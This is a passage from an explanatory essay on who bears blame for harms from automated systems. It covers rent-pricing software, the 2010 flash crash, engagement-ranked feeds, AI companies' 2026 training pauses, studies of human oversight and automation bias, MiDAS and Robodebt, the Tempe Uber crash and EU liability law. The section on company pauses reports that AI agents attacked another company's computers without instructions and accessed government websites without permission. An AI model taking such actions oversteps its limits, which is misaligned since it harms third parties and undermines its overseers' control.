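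The law treats this differently from the simulated price-setters. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits *agreements* that restrain trade. Two landlords who watch each other's advertised rents and separately raise their own have not agreed to anything. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Two programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating would probably be legal for the same reason, however much their customers lost. Prosecutors therefore concentrated on the landlords' agreement to give private data about their leases to a company that also advised their competitors.

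The Justice Department's complaint of August 2024 quotes a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the industry back. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted dozens of tenants to sue, reported that prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting RealPage's software and raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. That landlord might have raised rents anyway, so the figure does not measure the software's effect. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

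No court has decided which side is right. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' private information to calculate rents and to stop training its models on active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and promised to help the government's case against landlords (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

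Several landlords also settled. Fortune (2025) reported that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to renters and $7 million to settle a suit by nine states. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which binds another landlord, states that the court made no finding of wrongdoing and that LivCor admitted none.

In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements between renters and the companies they had sued over pricing software. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes this as the end of a major case but perhaps not of the dispute over such software. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented from landlords using the software between October 2018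 and November 2025. Some states have continued to press their own claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they asked a court to reject RealPage's argument that its deal with the Justice Department had made those claims pointless.

Renters will get money from the settlement, but because it includes no admissions, nobody has to give them the explanation that Kiener would say they are still owed.

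The RealPage case is a poor example of a harm that nobody can stop alone, because RealPage could change the program for every customer at once, and the settlement requires it to. A single landlord who gave up the software would have left all the others using it. Legislators can also act, and Fortune reports that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025. Such laws can ban a kind of program, so that nobody has to prove what the landlords agreed to.

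### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two federal regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies, and gives roughly this sequence:

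1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other.
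3. This reselling increased the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. Hardly anyone else was buying.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

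Meanwhile, many individual shares had lost their usual buyers, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before. Sales at half price did not qualify, so those sellers were left with their losses even though the market as a whole recovered.

On this account, nobody intended a crash. The fund wanted to reduce its risk and would have got a better price in a calm market. But it could have foreseen some danger. It had made a sale of similar size before, using both people and programs that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The regulators did not accuse the fund of breaking any rule.

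The exchange that trades the E-Mini disputed how much the fund's sale mattered, saying that the fund accounted for a small share of the volume and sold more than half its contracts while the price was recovering. In a 2017 article, the economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined records of individual accounts. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the remaining orders ahead of slower traders.

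In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel, in order to push the price down briefly and profit. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The government said that he had contributed to the crash, but he had switched off his main program several minutes before the worst of it, and he had used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash. He intended to deceive other traders, which was wrong whether or not it caused the crash, so a court could convict him without settling who or what caused the crash.

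The five-second halt shows that a process no participant controls can still be easy to stop. One trader who stopped selling would have made little difference, and 14 seconds was almost no time for a human supervisor to understand what was happening. The exchange could stop everyone because it had already written a rule that did not depend on knowing the cause. Regulators later required similar pauses for individual shares. In the mill example, the equivalent would be a gate on the river that closes whenever fish start to die, whoever is dumping.

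### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies use programs to decide which posts a person sees first. These programs usually predict engagement, meaning how likely someone is to click on, answer or share a post. People also engage with posts they dislike, so engagement is a flawed measure of what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's program chose for people with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The program showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose.

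Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested how changing the ranking of posts affects people's attitudes. Their article in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, describes a browser extension that reordered the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After ten days, volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder.

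These changes are small for one person, though the researchers compare them to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The ranking is the likely cause, because chance decided who saw which ranking. The volunteers knew they were in a study, and it is uncertain how long the effect would last.

Another experiment suggests that turning off a ranking algorithm may not reverse its effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's ranking or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranking moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched it off did not move back. The researchers argue that this is because the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched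 off. The experiment alone cannot establish whether a shift in political opinion is a harm.

An engagement measure can reward hostility even if nobody wants it to. In 2018, Facebook made a change that gave more weight to comments, shares and emoji reactions, intending to encourage contact between friends. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that the company's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on political posts and news.

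According to the *Washington Post*'s report on the documents, Facebook at first gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation. The company reduced the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and used Facebook about as much as before.

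A company that says competition forces it to maximise engagement has to explain that last result, because it lost very little by removing some of the harm. Other repairs might have meant a larger loss. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a 2020 memo about a proposal to stop favouring posts that were likely to spread through long chains of shares. According to the memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of the company, did not want to apply the change widely if it significantly reduced the interactions Facebook was trying to increase. He didn't intend to spread misinformation, but once he had the proposal, he was in the same position as the lake council after it read the catch figures.

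### Companies that say they cannot stop alone

In 2026, leaders of AI companies also said that competition limited what they could do, even while some of the companies were slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He says Anthropic can take some steps alone, such as giving outside evaluators the access an employee has, but that limits on the pace of progress need an agreement among companies or governments. Three days earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had written for OpenAI that no company could meet the challenge alone, but had also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when a system was too dangerous, "as we have done before".

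In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. There were also early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

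The second pause began on 20 September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without permission. A week later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), training resumed on 1 October.

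These pauses show that a leading company can stop its own training for safety reasons without its rivals' agreement, so the control condition for blame is easier to meet than talk of an unstoppable race suggests. If OpenAI had trained through the summer and its agents had done serious damage, it could not have claimed that competition left it no choice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted this when he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

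But a two-week pause is a weak test of how much a company would lose from a long one. In Ryan Greenblatt's model of two companies that are at most three months apart, a two-week delay would lower a company's chance of finishing first from 50 to about 42 per cent, and a three-month delay would lower it to zero. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual by pausing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

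The pauses also do not show that one company can slow the whole race. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Karnofsky had thought that rivals might laugh and carry on instead. But it is hard to attribute the endorsements to OpenAI's first pause, because the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed everybody at about the same time. An endorsement is also easy to give, and Altman explained that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

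Anthropic's later decisions show roughly how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to wait too. At the end of November it adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve the next one, and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind all the leading companies. The mill owners who would not filter alone but would welcome a rule for everyone were in a similar position. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not treat a short wait as ruinous.

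Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, doubts that AI companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei about the race but insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its head, proposed slowing down. A rule that holds everyone in place may be a good one, but the leader can gain from it, which is a reason for someone else to write it.

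Competition law makes this harder. Cartel law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and the rule that protects renters from coordinated landlords could also prevent AI companies from coordinating on caution. Amodei therefore wants government support for some kinds of agreement. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan report. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. If he is right, the law is less of an excuse for the companies' inaction than Amodei suggests.

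### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The nonprofits say in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

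The complaint cites the executives' own warnings as evidence. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has said that AI could destroy civilisation. People accused of causing harm usually say they could not have known, but these defendants will find it difficult to argue that. They can still dispute whether their models would cause the disaster, and whether honest public warnings should count against the people who gave them. Counting such warnings against executives would give them a reason to say less about the risks.

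The organisations are asking for an order about the future, so they do not have to prove which company would cause a catastrophe that has not happened. They also partly avoid the replacement excuse, because an order would bind all five companies at once and none could take over work that another gave up. But it would not bind developers in China, as the companies will probably point out. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. When it appeared on 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

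The plaintiffs treat the race as a set of decisions by five identifiable companies. Amodei (2026) gave a fairly similar account in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He and the plaintiffs disagree about which choices are acceptable, and about whether a company that takes part in the race can be trusted to make them.

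### Missing comparisons and surviving documents

Nobody can observe what would have happened on 6 May 2010 without the fund's sale, or in the autumn of 2026 without OpenAI's pauses. The German petrol study and the experiments with feeds come closer to a fair comparison, but the petrol study has to infer who used the software. The feed experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they cannot show how politicians and newspapers would behave if a company changed the ranking for all its users and angry posts no longer had an advantage.

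Internal documents tend to turn up where somebody knew something. Prosecutors demand a company's messages because they already suspect it, and employees leak memos that contain warnings. A harm that everyone overlooked produces no such memo and seldom leads to a lawsuit, so the frequency of guilty knowledge in famous cases is a poor guide to how common it is elsewhere. Guilty knowledge is still common enough in those cases to make "nobody intended this" a weak defence until someone has searched the files. Even if the search finds a data scientist's warning, the warning does not prove that the people in charge had read it. The Facebook memo is unusual because it records the answer of the person who could have made the change. No comparable record has appeared for the petrol stations.

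## Evidence on human supervisors of automated decisions

The flash crash of 2010 was too fast for human supervisors. Decisions about benefits, jobs and medical treatment usually leave more time, and lawmakers often rely on a person to check the software's recommendations. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such checks. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasize officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that the checks protect anyone.

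According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot check automated decisions in the way that oversight policies require. These policies therefore make flawed software look safe to adopt. They also shift the blame for its failures from the managers who chose the software to the staff who use it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People who defer to an automated system check the facts less carefully, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice against the evidence in front of them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner. Their captains did not object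 because they thought the cruiser's sophisticated defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

People also reject good advice. Green reports that American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The judges' full authority to refuse the advice only helps if they use it in the right cases.

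In an invented example, a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a program's errors but also reverses 4 per cent of its correct decisions.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Weak program | Strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 300 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 180 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 28 | 38 |
| Program with reviewer | 208 | 68 |

The same reviewer improves the weak program and makes the strong one worse. In general, a review reduces the number of errors only if:

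c × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. If the program errs 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one for the review to reduce errors. A real reviewer might also catch a smaller share of a more accurate program's errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations only use systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to detect.

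Experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, a person with AI would outperform a person without it about 65 times in 100. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

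*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the results of an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and the same co-authors, which covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. Where people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

These averages come from very different tasks, few of which involved harm. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with human checks on only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly, averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. A supervisor who slightly worsens routine decisions may still be worth having if, once in ten thousand cases, they stop a decision that would kill somebody.

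### Planted errors and biased advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance on automated advice by planting errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

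Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. The doctors had 75 minutes and could use ordinary medical references, so lack of time is probably not the main reason. But the comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

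Biased advice is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applications with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates for each of the 16 jobs were equally qualified men of different races. People who worked without AI, or with neutral AI, picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people with biased AI picked the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Each choice was defensible, because the candidates were equally qualified. The bias shows only when somebody counts many choices together, which a person who approves one application at a time may never do.

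In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who work in recruitment and banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a program that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned them that the second could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two programs' advice equally often. They tended to favour women when they had no AI advice, but favoured men when advised by the discriminatory program.

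These professionals often did not follow the program's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They therefore let in some of the program's bias and lost much of its accuracy. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the software. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should continuously monitor the results of such decisions as well as reviewing them one by one.

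*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

### Cases in which human judgement helped

In American child protection, teams of social workers have a few minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one county with a sample of 4,681. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were free to ignore it. Children in these families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams did not investigate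 more families overall.

The trial shows that the software helped the social workers. Testing whether their involvement improved on the software's own decisions would have required a third group of families for whom the software decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated from their data how the software would have done, and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than the software alone, both at protecting children and at treating groups equally. This is weaker evidence than the trial itself, but there is a plausible reason for the result. The score came only from past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just alleged and what had recently changed in the family. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to discuss such changes more.

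Radiologists have also done well with AI outside the laboratory. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other, with no increase in false alarms. The radiologists in Dratsch's study did badly because 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong. Doctors who rely heavily on an accurate machine can do well for years, but they may not notice when it stops being accurate.

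Warnings can help human supervisors notice a system's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the cues. Language models do part of the supervising here, and the method would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

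Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy less than volunteers in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of other doctors. This counts against wholesale copying but does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong report. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so nobody knows very well what supervisors do at work.

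Of the conditions that might make supervision useful, having information the software lacks has the best support in these studies. The social workers had such information, whereas Gaudeul's professionals were given the same facts about each applicant as the program. Time and authority are probably necessary but not sufficient. A supervisor who lacks either cannot help, but the doctors in Pakistan had about twelve minutes a case and were free to ignore the advice, and they still did worse when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, though the experiments also differed in other ways that could explain this.

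### False debts in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to review claims for unemployment benefit. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it replaced an old computer system and 400 employees who had reviewed claims and investigated discrepancies. MiDAS found fraud twice as often as the old process. The state seized tax refunds and took money from the wages of people it accused, and some lost their homes. The accused could appeal, but the procedure was confusing and there were too few staff to hear so many cases.

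The state's own review, which Robert Charette described in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. The software alone decided 40,195 fraud cases, and 85 per cent of those decisions were wrong. A person played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those decisions were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. It was still a poor safeguard, because almost half of the fraud findings were wrong even when a person was involved.

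Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake between 2015 and 2019. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden it during the 13 fortnights on benefits. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt the department sent out about 20,000 letters a week and in effect left the checking of the software to the people it accused, who had to find payslips that were often several years old.

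| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of error | About 44,000 false findings of fraud | At least A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims against about 433,000 people |
| Human checking removed | Staff who reviewed claims and investigated discrepancies | Officials who checked a person's actual earnings |
| Who paid | The state, which refunded about $21 million and later settled for $20 million | The national government, which cancelled or refunded the debts and agreed to pay further compensation |

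Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for violating their right to due process, and the settlement followed a few months later. The plaintiffs did not have to show that any official had wanted to accuse innocent people.

The search for guilty individuals went further in Australia. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration. But he saw too little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission then obtained many more documents. Its July 2023 report describes how government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and how the proposal reached the cabinet without that warning. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised several ministers and senior officials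 by name, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who rejected the findings. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Neither government could easily blame a clerk for approving the false debts, because both had largely removed the clerks. The Australian inquiry therefore had to look at the people who designed and defended the scheme. If clerks had approved each debt after a few seconds' thought, they might have prevented very few of the false ones, but senior officials could have blamed them.

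### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*.

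The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crossing. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether its drivers were watching the road.

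Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the crash before these outcomes were known. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish observes that news coverage soon turned to Vasquez after the police released a video of her looking down, and that Tempe's police chief suggested early on that Uber would probably not be at fault.

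Elish's older examples show how a system's design can put people in this position. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, by which they meant the operators and not the people who had designed the control room.

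In 2009 an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a confused crew. Elish points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Yet long periods of automated flight make pilots less able to take over, because they become less alert and less practised.

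Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. The operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame for its overdoses. Elish gives two reasons. The operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the overdoses. By contrast, Vasquez's case became public at once, with a video.

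The term can make a supervisor sound more innocent than she was. Vasquez could have watched the road and knew that watching it was her job, so she met both the control and the knowledge conditions for blame. The unfairness is that she was convicted while little happened to anyone else. Uber also had control, since it chose the software, the braking and the number of people in the car. It had reason to know that people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene. A driver who looks away for a few seconds and a company that can expect some of its drivers to do so have both failed to take care.

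Companies and officials sometimes blame the people who use an automated system for its errors. Green recounts that when police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to use such a system, Green thinks they bear more responsibility than the officers.

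### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

Vasquez's treatment might reflect one prosecutor's choices, but survey experiments suggest a wider tendency. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The first driver steered, and the second could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine.

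In some of the stories, the first driver was steering safely until the second intervened and caused the death. People then put most of the blame on the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. If one was a human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less, whether the human was steering, as in a car with emergency braking, or supervising, as Vasquez was.

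Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty software, and that general safety rules may be needed. But the participants read short descriptions and had nothing at stake, while jurors hear evidence for days and can ask what the company knew.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human-driven cars for similar mistakes, however difficult the situation was. The earlier result therefore does not mean that people are generally lenient towards machines. One possible explanation for both results is that people readily blame a machine when it is alone, but blame it less when a human nearby could have prevented the harm. If so, a company can reduce the blame its product attracts by adding a supervisor, even one who is unlikely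 to prevent any harm.

### European rules on supervision and liability

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

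Article 14 goes further than many of the rules in Green's survey, because it also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness does not eliminate the bias. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify what the machine did, and Gaudeul's professionals followed a program after a warning that it could lead them to discriminate. The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the law should require tests of whether human oversight works. Green would go further and require a public agency to publish evidence that its software suits the decision and that the proposed supervision works. The agency could not start using the software until the public had reviewed and approved its case.

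A second European law deals with harm that supervision has failed to prevent. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and for the first time it expressly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove three things:

1. The product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.
2. The person suffered damage of a kind that the directive covers.
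3. The defect caused the damage.

Lawyers call this strict liability, because the manufacturer has to pay even if it was not at fault. The court does not need to establish what anyone at the company intended, foresaw or should have foreseen, so it does not matter that a learning program's behaviour surprised everyone who built it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely. The directive is the legal counterpart of Kiener's strict answerability, except that the manufacturer owes money rather than an explanation.

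The directive also makes a moral crumple zone less useful to a company. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together caused the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. If a crash like the one in Tempe happened in Europe with a car that the directive covered, Herzberg's family could claim from the manufacturer by proving that the software was defective. The manufacturer could not reduce the payment by pointing to a driver who had been looking at her phone, but it could still argue that Herzberg was partly at fault for crossing where she did. The directive does not affect criminal law, so prosecutors could still charge the driver alone.

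Under one defence, a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded it from its law. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look.

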